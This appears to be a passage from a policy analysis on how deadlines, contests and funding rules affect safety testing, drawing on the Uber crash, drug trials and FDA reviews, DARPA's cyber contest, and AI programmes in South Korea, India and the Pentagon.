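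On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. When it detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited one second because engineers had programmed it to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The operator had been looking at a phone.

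Business Insider later described a possible connection between that programming and the demonstration. In November 2017, a product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride, such as a sudden stop. Within days, employees learned that engineers were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. The timing suggests a link, but the engineers had another reason to suppress needless hard braking, which is also dangerous in traffic. They were relying on the operator to respond in an emergency.

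The safety board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against the inattention that automation encourages. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had rarely checked recordings of its operators, and the board found that removing the second operator weakened supervision further. The board did not name the demonstration, the target for the taxi service or any other deadline as a cause.

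The evidence about the schedule therefore comes from journalists' sources and internal documents. It establishes that Uber's self-driving unit was under pressure, but the case that the demonstration led Uber to remove the second operator is weak. Uber made that change about six months before the planned visit, and more test miles would also have helped with the taxi service. After the crash, Uber stopped testing in self-driving mode on public roads for nine months and then resumed with two operators, so it lost any time it had gained.

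### Drug companies with one product

Measured evidence on how money affects testing comes from other industries. In a 2004 working paper, *Organizational Scope and Investment*, the economists Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that listed companies took into human trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared companies that had never successfully developed a drug with large, established ones. Phase I trials mainly test safety and dose, Phase II trials test for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test it on many more patients.

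The young companies were more likely to advance a drug from Phase I to Phase II. Their Phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their drugs went on to Phase III or won approval. If they had simply been better at choosing drugs, more of those they advanced should have succeeded.

This pattern was stronger among young companies with large cash reserves, so a shortage of cash does not explain it. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug, since the company might have no purpose without it. Managers with several drugs could drop a weak one and keep their jobs. A company with little money may be desperate to reach the next phase, but it also needs money to start the next trial, while a company with large reserves can afford to continue with a drug it should give up.

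Having other products to sell may therefore protect testing better than having cash. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, as an established drug company might drop one candidate among several. The comparison is imperfect because a weak drug that reaches Phase II must pass more trials before anyone can sell it, whereas an AI model released after poor testing goes straight to customers. Young drug companies may also differ from established ones in ways that affect which drugs they develop, so their structure may not explain the whole difference.

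### Earnings targets and injuries at work

Every quarter, investors compare listed companies' profits with analysts' forecasts. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel examined whether managers endanger workers to meet those forecasts. They matched the financial results of more than 800 American companies with injury records from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011.

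About one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness in years when a company met or barely beat its forecast, compared with one in 27 in other years. The difference is about 12%, or 46 more cases a year for every 10,000 workers. Companies that barely reach a forecast are the most likely to have strained to do so. Unusually strong demand, which can raise both profits and injuries, is unlikely to explain the difference, because injuries weren't high at companies that beat their forecasts comfortably.

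Caskey and Ozel found that the extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, such as training and maintenance, which managers can reduce without immediately stopping production. An AI developer can likewise cut spending on open-ended red teaming this quarter, and customers may not notice for a long time. But the study measured an association in physical workplaces, so it can't show how much a listed AI developer would cut.

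The relationship was weaker where unions were stronger, where companies did more business with the government and where injury claims had a larger effect on employers' premiums for workers' insurance. Managers apparently took fewer risks with safety when someone could object or when accidents raised their own costs. Insurance may not have the same effect on AI developers. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

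## Government programmes and prize contests with cutoffs

Governments that fund AI often have their own deadlines, such as a summit, a contest round or the end of a budget year. Officials in South Korea, India and the United States have recently set tight deadlines for AI developers or for their own staff. Nobody has published evidence that a developer shortened its safety tests to meet one of these deadlines, and the Korean and American programmes both ran late. Older grants and contests have longer records, which help explain when deadlines encourage haste.

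### South Korea's elimination rounds

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies and public bodies can adapt. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, and planned to cut them in stages to two. ETRI, a government research institute on NC AI's team, began full-scale work in August. The first results came on 15 January 2026, so the teams had about five months at most.

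The ministry dropped two teams in that round, although people had expected it to drop one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). NC AI missed a benchmark threshold. Digital Today's *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* explains that Naver Cloud failed the originality test because it had reused some weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Reusing another developer's work saves time, so the originality rule left every team with more to build before the same date.

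The ministry then invited applications for a vacant place. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao all said they weren't considering applying, and many in the industry thought the risks of trying again outweighed the benefits, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Motif Technologies, a start-up, took the place and joined the three survivors for the second round. The ministry eliminated Motif in the results it announced on 18 August.

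서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives the scores in detail.

| Part of the second round | Maximum points | Average of the four teams | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Benchmark run by a Korean government agency | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG, 29.5 |
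| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG, 7.6 |

Safety counted for only a small part of the evaluation. It was one of seven areas in the Korean agency's benchmark, alongside mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, the Korean language and following instructions. If the agency weighted them equally, safety was worth about 2 points out of 100. The best team scored 13.4 points on the benchmark and the average was 13.05, so the lowest-scoring team was at most about 1.4 points behind the best across all seven areas. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry also praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, so the experts may have given some credit for these, but their published criteria were strategy and technology, results and plans, and wider impact.

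A team with two spare weeks before the evaluation therefore had little reason to spend them on red teaming. If eliminated, it would lose access to chips that the ministry estimated would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per surviving team to rent for the next six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. Press accounts of the rules mention no separate penalty for lateness, but a team without a model to submit would presumably have scored nothing and lost its place. Elimination can also hurt a company's reputation. An industry official told Nam that people had worried from the start that the losers would look technically weak.

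The second round also led to a dispute over whether teams could train for the test. Motif's model scored 47 on the international index and LG's scored 31, but the ministry's formula reduced that 16-point lead to about 4. Motif asked for an explanation (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). People in the industry said that AfterQuery, an American data company, had approached contestants in July with data and methods for raising their scores on particular benchmarks. The ministry replied that Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, had found no sign of systematic memorisation. Critics answered that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's output and can't tell how a team trained it (서, 2026, *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*).

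The allegation remains unproven, but Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the same temptation, because teams must use the same weeks to train for a benchmark and to run safety tests that hardly affect the result. The ministry has been considering different scoring weights for the third round but had not settled them as of August, so the remaining teams could not know whether more work on safety would help them.

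The contest's dates have slipped. The second round was due to end in June or July, but the results came in mid-August. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry first planned the third round for the end of 2026 but now expects to choose the two finalists in February 2027. A separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme for frontier models is due to start in March 2027. None of the reports attributes the delays to safety testing. Officials were arguing about whether the contest still made sense when, as the minister Bae Kyung-hoon put it, AI trends were changing every three to six months.

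Extending the deadline for every team doesn't remove the pressure in a contest like this, because rivals can use the extra weeks to raise their scores. A team could spend more time on safety with less risk of losing only if the ministry gave safety more points or required teams to meet a minimum safety standard to stay in.

### India's summit launches

The IndiaAI Mission, an Indian government programme that began in 2024, gives selected developers subsidised access to chips. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a large language model and offered it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Officials later said they wanted Indian models ready for the AI Impact Summit, which the government was hosting in New Delhi in February 2026.

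Sarvam met the date and presented two models at the summit, one with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 105 billion. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, also presented a 17-billion-parameter model there. A developer that missed the summit would have lost publicity and the goodwill of its main sponsor, but the government announced no fine or loss of chips for lateness. It also appears to have set no minimum period of safety testing, and no tester has publicly complained of having too little time. There is not enough public information to tell whether the testing was adequate or rushed.

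A summit sets a deadline for announcing a model, which is easier to meet safely than a deadline for releasing one. Sarvam published its models' files in March, about two weeks after presenting the models. It could have used that time for more tests before outsiders could download them, although it may not have. OpenAI also presented GPT-4o's voice mode before releasing it. Officials can therefore present a national model at a summit without asking the developer to release it that day.

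### The Pentagon's 30-day target

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed an AI strategy directing officials to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use "within 30 days of public release". The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, made this "a primary procurement criterion". The memo sets no fine for late delivery, but a supplier that can't keep up would be at a disadvantage when the Pentagon next buys models.

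The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The "blockers" it tells officials to eliminate include policies on testing, evaluation and certification that slow experiments and fielding. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Officials must also report how quickly they deploy AI in seven priority projects, but the memo requires no comparable monthly report on how well the systems were tested.

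Hegseth has also redefined "responsible AI". In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he says it means truthful systems "employed securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department". This definition excludes illegal uses but doesn't specify how much testing a lawful use needs.

The 30 days start after public release, so the target doesn't directly shorten a developer's own tests. If OpenAI holds a model back for another month, the Pentagon's deadline also moves by a month. The target puts time pressure on the officials who must decide whether a model that is safe enough for the public is also suitable for soldiers. They must check how it handles military data and how it behaves when connected to military systems, and a developer's tests may not have covered either.

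Thirty days is very short by the Pentagon's past standards. Before staff can use new software, officials must grant an authority to operate, a formal acceptance of its security risks. ExecutiveGov reports that, according to one official, this can take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date. The department is trying out AI agents that would do some of the paperwork. If they save time, officials could approve software faster without testing less.

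The Pentagon took much longer than 30 days to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its website for AI tools. When the site opened in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and other products would soon join Google's Gemini, according to DefenseScoop. By February OpenAI was describing how it would keep military data separate from its commercial models (Breaking Defense, 2026). In June the launch was expected in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). The Pentagon added ChatGPT for unclassified work on 31 August, "after months of security testing" (Nextgov/FCW, 2026).

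The case suggests that security testers could still hold up a launch nearly eight months after the memo. It is weaker evidence about safety in general, because security testing mostly concerns leaks and intruders, and a secure model can still give a commander bad advice. Outsiders also don't know how much of the delay testing caused, since contract talks can take months too. The Pentagon dropped its plan to add Anthropic's Claude, for instance, because of a dispute over restrictions on its use.

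The 30-day target is likely to matter more for upgrades. Once a product is on the website, officials can replace the model behind it without repeating all the work of the first approval. An upgrade can still behave quite differently from its predecessor, as SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra. No public record lists when each upgrade arrived and which tests the Pentagon ran on it, so outsiders can't tell whether testing has become shorter. A bipartisan Senate bill would require new reports from the Pentagon's large AI suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

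### How a milestone grant pays

Many public grants pay a fixed amount for each milestone, such as a finished design or a successful demonstration, much as investors release money in tranches. The amount stays the same whatever the work cost, so a month of testing that isn't part of a milestone earns nothing and delays the next payment.

Funders decide how much a company loses for reaching a milestone late, and NASA treated two companies very differently. In 2006 it agreed to help SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler develop spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station. Rocketplane Kistler was due to receive $207 million, but it failed to raise enough private money by an agreed date. NASA ended the agreement in 2007, after paying about $32 million, and offered the remaining money to other companies.

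SpaceX was also late, completing its demonstration flights in May 2012 instead of 2009 as planned. NASA kept paying, and raised SpaceX's total from $278 million to $396 million. Much of the increase went to new milestones for extra tests and other work to reduce risk before the flights, so SpaceX earned money by testing more. NASA had good reasons to be patient, because SpaceX was making visible progress and the agency needed the cargo delivered. Rocketplane Kistler's missed milestone, by contrast, suggested that the company might never finish.

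### Budgets that expire

Funders have deadlines too. When the US Congress gives an agency money for one year, the agency must usually commit it by 30 September or lose the use of it. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), the economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney examined how this deadline affects government contracts.

Liebman and Mahoney found that between 2004 and 2009, US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the financial year as in an average week, almost 9% of the year's total. They think agencies keep money in reserve during the year in case something urgent comes up, then spend what is left in September, even on projects they would have rejected earlier in the year.

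To measure quality, they used official ratings of 686 large information technology projects, worth about $130 billion in all. Projects that began in the last week of the year were between 2.2 and 5.6 times as likely as others to be rated below the middle of the scale, depending on the method of comparison. Congress lets the Department of Justice carry unspent money over for later technology projects, and the department's technology spending rose only slightly at the end of the year. The one large project it began in the last week had a good rating, but a single project is very weak evidence.

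Liebman and Mahoney did not measure testing. The ratings reflect cost, schedule and managers' judgement, and a poorly rated project may have been a bad idea from the start. The deadline also applies to signing a contract, not to finishing the work. Once an agency has committed the money, it generally has five more years to pay the bills, so an expiring budget need not force a developer to deliver by September. But officials may still sign a hurried contract that says too little about testing, leaving the developer with no duty to do more.

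### Points for speed and accuracy in DARPA's contest

Contest organisers can decide exactly how much each hour affects a team's result. One example is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA from 2023 to August 2025, in which both speed and accuracy mattered. Seven finalists built systems that searched large programs for security flaws and repaired them with no human help. DARPA had planted most of the flaws, and it checked that each repair stopped the attack without breaking the program.

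A team earned up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed and up to 6 for repairing it. It could also earn smaller amounts for related tasks and a bonus for matching its findings correctly. Each answer's value fell steadily from 100% when a challenge opened to 50% when it closed.

Suppose a challenge lasts 12 hours and a system has a repair ready after one hour. If correct, the repair earns 5.75 points. Three more hours of checking would reduce that to 5. If the unchecked repair has a 70% chance of being right, it is worth about 4 points on average, so checking is worthwhile if it raises the chance above 81%. A gradual reduction like this can still reward testing. But a repair is worth 3 points just before the close and nothing just after, so a system with an unchecked repair in the last minute should submit it.

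To discourage wild guesses, DARPA also multiplied a team's points on a challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's answers that were correct.

| Share of answers correct | Share of points kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% |
| 75% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 93.8% |
| 25% | 68.4% |
| 10% | 34.4% |

This penalty is very light for a team that is usually right. A team with nine correct answers out of ten and 40 points would lose only about 0.04 points for one more wrong answer, so it should submit an extra repair even if the chance of success is only 1%. A team that is right half the time would lose much more for another mistake. The rule is good at stopping a system from flooding the organisers with guesses, but it doesn't make anyone check doubtful answers. That was acceptable in a contest where DARPA tested every repair and a bad one hurt nobody, but using a repair with a 1% chance of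 working on a hospital's computers would be reckless.

Together, the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted. The average repair took 45 minutes. Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung, won the $4 million first prize with 393 points. It was also among the most accurate teams, with more than 90% of its answers correct.

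The penalty may have decided second place. Theori, a security company, found 34 flaws and repaired 20, while Trail of Bits found 28 and repaired 19. But only about 44% of Theori's answers were correct, compared with 89% for Trail of Bits. Theori finished third with 211 points to Trail of Bits' 219, and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. A team with 44% accuracy on every challenge would keep about 90% of its points, so without the penalty Theori would have had roughly 233 and come second. This estimate is rough because accuracy varied between challenges, and Theori might have guessed more under a different rule.

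### The race to the Moon

The Google Lunar XPRIZE had much harsher penalties for delay. In 2007 the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs contests, offered $20 million from Google to the first privately funded team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition video. The second team would get $5 million, and bonuses brought the total to $30 million. Under the original rules, the first prize would fall to $15 million after 2012, and the contest would end in 2014. A team that spent an extra month on tests could lose the whole first prize if a competitor landed in the meantime.

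The foundation moved the final date first to the end of 2015, then to 2016, to 2017 and finally to 31 March 2018. It made some of these extensions depend on progress. In 2015, for example, it said the contest would continue to 2017 only if at least one team had a confirmed launch contract by the end of 2015. SpaceIL, an Israeli team, soon produced one. In January 2018 the foundation announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch in time, and it let the contest end without awarding the main prizes.

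Each extension gave the teams time to finish work they would otherwise have had to rush or abandon. It also weakened the reason to hurry by making the next deadline less believable, as the possibility of a waiver from an investor does. But a team that had spent heavily to meet an early deadline gained nothing by meeting it.

The foundation did pay for some testing along the way. In January 2015 it awarded five teams a total of $5.25 million for showing judges that their landing systems, rovers or cameras worked in trials on Earth. A team could win one of these awards even if it never reached the Moon.

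No team launched an unready craft to win the prize, but the rule was only a small part of the reason. Several teams couldn't raise the tens of millions of dollars that a rocket cost, and skipping tests would not have helped them. SpaceIL continued after the prize expired and launched in February 2019. Its craft crashed on the Moon that April after a sensor failed and the main engine shut down. The prize deadline had passed more than a year before the crash, so it can't have been the direct cause. No private company made a soft landing on the Moon until February 2024, almost six years after the last deadline, which suggests that even the extended dates were far too early.

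An AI developer in a similar contest would be in a more dangerous position because releasing a trained model costs little. A week before the cutoff, the developer would need a reason other than cost to wait.

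## What review deadlines did to drug safety

Researchers can study the effect of deadlines on drugs in far more detail than on AI models, because regulators record when they approved each drug and keep collecting reports of the harm it does. In the United States, the deadlines apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug, and not to the company's own trials, which typically last five to ten years and finish before the FDA's review period begins. Guedj and Scharfstein found that companies have other reasons to push a weak drug forward.

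The evidence therefore concerns reviewers who must check someone else's product in a fixed time, a position closer to METR's or AISI's than to an AI developer's. But nobody may sell a drug until the FDA approves it, and AI evaluators usually lack the power to block a release.

### The bargain of 1992

Critics of the FDA used to complain that it took too long to approve drugs, not that it rejected too many. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that the agency spends on reviewers. In return, the agency must finish 90% of reviews on time. A drug that would be a significant advance gets a six-month priority review. Other drugs originally got 12 months, which Congress and the agency shortened to 10 after 1997. Since 2012, the review period for most new drugs has started 60 days after the company applies.

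A drug application can run to 100,000 pages. Reviewers decide whether to approve the drug, and they also settle the dose, the permitted uses and the label, which tells doctors about side effects and which patients shouldn't take it. A hurried reviewer can approve a drug that is too dangerous, or approve a useful drug with the wrong dose or an incomplete warning.

The FDA risks losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it misses its review target, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). A late decision is visible immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. Once a review is late, it no longer counts towards the target, so the agency has much less reason to finish it soon.

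The FDA can also meet the deadline by rejecting the drug, which sends the work back to the company. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, suggest why a hurried agency might lean towards approval. Officials cite the number of new drugs as evidence of their productivity, and companies and patients protest against rejections, while nobody can identify the people whom a rejection saved from injury.

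### Approvals in the last two months

Carpenter and colleagues studied the approval timing of 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the agency would approve a drug still under review. After adjusting for the pattern before 1992, they found that a priority drug's chance rose eightfold between the fourth month and the deadline in the sixth, then dropped almost twelvefold by the eighth.

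Approvals of standard drugs peaked in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth month after the deadline was shortened to 10. This is convincing evidence that the deadline caused the bunching, because a peak caused by the natural pace of the work would not have moved when the rules changed. The estimates rise again about three months after each deadline. The FDA can take three extra months if a company sends important new information late in the review, so these later peaks probably reflect extended deadlines.

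In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that the work behind approvals bunched before the deadline was worse. Drugs approved in the two months before the deadline had 5.5 times higher odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. Their odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times higher.

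A *News Briefs* summary of the study names some of the drugs that were approved at the deadline and later caused problems. One was the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Much of the evidence against Vioxx came from large trials that ended after the FDA approved it, so a few more weeks reviewing the original application might not have revealed the danger.

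The 2012 study covers more years and tests the result in more ways. Carpenter and colleagues examined 337 drugs approved after the law took effect and compared those approved in the deadline month or the month before with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status, the company's experience and the year of application. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from their published standard errors.

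| Problem after approval | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.54 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If 10% of other drugs later received a black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 27% of near-deadline drugs did. The range for withdrawals is very wide because companies withdraw few drugs, so a handful of cases can change the estimate a lot. The result for discontinued dosage forms could easily be due to chance.

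Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when officials consult outside experts and write the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about a rush to finish labels at the end of reviews. The agency also consulted its advisory committees less often once it had deadlines. It may have consulted them even less often for near-deadline drugs, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two models. If this explanation is right, reviewers rushed the label because it came last, and AI developers can rush safety testing for the same reason.

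### The FDA's objections

FDA staff have disputed the safety findings, though not the bunching. Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues wrote to the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that the link was not robust once they corrected the data. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn defended their conclusion in the same issue. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later wrote that the 2012 study contained several clear errors and left out obvious factors that could affect both the timing of an approval and the drug's safety. Using a cleaned data set and including some of those factors, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship between the two.

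An application's difficulty could affect both when a drug is approved and how safe it proves to be. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, while a drug with puzzling side effects may take all the time available. The second drug would be more likely to cause trouble even if nobody had rushed. But if difficulty explained everything, drugs approved after the deadline should be the most troublesome, and the 2008 study found fewer problems among them than among near-deadline drugs. Reviewers who had already missed the deadline may have used the extra time to resolve their doubts.

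The FDA's fullest answer is *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), a new analysis of the agency's own records. It covers 219 drugs that companies submitted from November 1997 onward and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 30 had received a new boxed warning and 11 had left the market for safety reasons. *Priority Review Drugs Have Higher Likelihood of Getting Boxed Warning After Approval* (Mezher, 2017) reports that how close a drug's approval was to the FDA's target date did not predict either outcome.

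Two other characteristics did predict new warnings. Drugs with a boxed warning from the start were 3.88 times as likely to receive another, and priority drugs were 3.51 times as likely as standard ones to receive one. Priority drugs get a shorter review, but they are also often for serious illnesses, for which doctors and patients accept more risk, so the second figure is not necessarily evidence against faster review. Schick, Miller and colleagues concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen the later problems from the data that companies submit. If so, more time with the same data would not have helped.

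The FDA's researchers had better access to the records than Carpenter did, but they were judging their own agency's work. Their sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. If two-fifths of the 219 drugs were approved near the deadline, for instance, an effect on boxed warnings would be hard to distinguish from chance unless those drugs had about twice the odds of the others. For withdrawals, they would need more than three times the odds.

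Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), who had no part in the original dispute, did find a moderate effect. Their paper, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 new products for a median of almost 12 years. Near-deadline approvals had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, with a 95% range from 1.2 to 3.1. The team urged caution in interpreting the findings, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics* (2017).

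This result does not directly contradict the FDA's. Downing and colleagues included biologics (medicines made in living cells, such as antibodies), which they found had nearly twice the rate of problems. They also counted the FDA's safety communications, which made up 59 of their 123 events. Schick, Miller and colleagues studied only conventional small-molecule drugs and counted only boxed warnings and withdrawals. Either difference, or chance, could explain the disagreement.

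In the same study, products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later problems, which makes it hard to blame speed alone. Those reviews were probably short because the evidence was clear, but their record is still a good reason not to assume that every fast decision is hasty.

| Study | Drugs | Were near-deadline approvals less safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008 | New drugs approved after 1992 | Yes, with about four to six times the odds of serious problems |
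| Carpenter and colleagues, 2012 | 337 | Yes, with about three to seven times the odds |
| Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli | A corrected version of the 2012 data | No robust or significant difference |
| Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017 | 219 | No association |
| Downing and colleagues, 2017 | 222 | Yes, with about twice the rate |

The finding that approvals bunch before review deadlines still stands after the dispute, but the sevenfold increase in withdrawals does not, because it depended on very few cases and on data whose accuracy the FDA contests. The evidence is compatible with anything from no extra risk to about twice the risk, and somewhat favours a small effect over none.

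This also doesn't show that the 1992 law made drugs less safe overall. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006) found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the law. The fees paid for many more reviewers, whose work may have offset the harm from rushing a minority of decisions. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, since patients also got useful drugs sooner.

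### December, month-ends and holidays

Regulators can rush approvals even when no law sets a deadline. Cohen and colleagues examined 3,312 American drug applications and 4,871 approvals in the European Union, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month.

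Official targets don't explain this pattern, because they differ between countries and run from the date of each application. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so an annual quota would have produced a peak then. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but only in the United States. They rose before the Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the United States or Europe. Cohen and colleagues think officials like to finish pending work before a break or a new year.

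Doctors, patients and companies reported about 20% more suspected side effects for drugs approved in December than for drugs approved at other times for the same diseases. Chance could explain the American estimate with the fullest set of controls, but it is a less likely explanation for the European one. Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more reports in the United States and 8% more in the EU. The problem was worse in years when regulators left more approvals until December. When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, American reports per December drug were about 10% higher.

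Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others in their chemistry or biological targets, and that their reviews had not taken unusually long. These findings suggest that regulators were not saving their most complicated cases for the end of the year.

Companies might instead time their weakest applications so that the FDA decides on them when it is busy and less careful. To get a decision in December, a company would apply in February for a standard review or in June for a priority one. But drugs whose decisions were due in December had no more side effects than others, and only the drugs that the FDA approved that month had more.

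Popular drugs also get more reports because more people take them. The American results held after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for how widely each drug was used, though a report records only a suspicion that the drug caused the harm.

This research avoids part of the dispute over the FDA's deadlines. A difficult drug may take longer to review, but there is no obvious reason why its review should be more likely to end just before Thanksgiving. However, reports of side effects are a less reliable measure of safety than withdrawals and black-box warnings, because a regulator or company withdraws a drug or adds a warning only after examining the evidence.

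Cohen and colleagues also estimated how many deaths the rush might cause. They assumed that the United States and the EU approve 77 drugs each December, and that a drug approved at another time has about 1,200 reports of side effects. If each December drug has 20% more, that adds about 18,500 reports a year. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raised the figure to as many as 9,000.

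Even the lower figure is uncertain. The reports cover deaths that somebody suspected a drug of causing, and many of the patients were already very ill. The figure of 77 drugs also looks high, because the study's own sample implies an average of about 43 December approvals a year, even with the Asian countries included. Cohen and colleagues may have used more recent, busier years or counted some drugs more than once. With 43 drugs instead of 77, the same calculation gives about 800 deaths.

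They also caution that the extra side effects don't prove that patients were worse off overall. If regulators are normally too strict, a hurried approval may give people a drug that prevents more deaths than it causes, and the study had no data on those benefits. But an agency that is too strict should relax its standards all year, not only in December. Cohen and colleagues suggest the agency could re-examine December approvals in January.

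### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced national priority vouchers for a few selected drugs. A company with a voucher could expect a decision one to two months after completing its application, instead of 10 to 12 months. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five aims, including addressing a public health crisis, moving production to the United States and lowering prices.

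The FDA planned to save much of the time by starting its review before the application was complete. Companies had to send their manufacturing information and draft label at least 60 days before the final application, and reviewers looked at other parts as they arrived. This resembles testing an AI model's earlier checkpoints, except that the drug doesn't change while reviewers wait for the remaining data. The agency also reserved the right to take longer if the trial results were ambiguous or the review was unusually complex.

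According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs by 12 November 2026. Several reached patients at least eight months sooner than they would have otherwise. Some reviews were probably easier than others. One approval was for a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, whose active ingredient doctors had prescribed for years, and another was for the first gene therapy for inherited deafness.

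Staff objected to both the speed and the way officials made decisions. The Associated Press reported in January 2026 that people inside the agency doubted whether the officials approving drugs under the programme had the legal authority to do so. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said at a conference in June that the timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *Former OND head criticizes CNPV program* by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation.

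Critics also worried that the administration was rewarding companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by cutting prices, according to McGovern. Barrie (2026) reported in *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* that experts had repeatedly questioned how the FDA chose the winners. Even companies that might benefit wanted clearer rules, and they suggested improvements at a public hearing in June, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA's CNPV program*. Industry groups later asked the agency to be more open about the pilot and its future, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*.

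In its defence, the FDA says it sped up the review but kept the same standard. Voucher drugs had to meet the same legal requirements as any others. Review teams wrote their own recommendations, a council of senior staff from several fields discussed them, and the centre responsible for that type of drug made the final decision. Reviewers could apparently still resist the timetable. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the FDA had postponed two decisions after its scientists raised concerns about safety and effectiveness, including the death of a patient.

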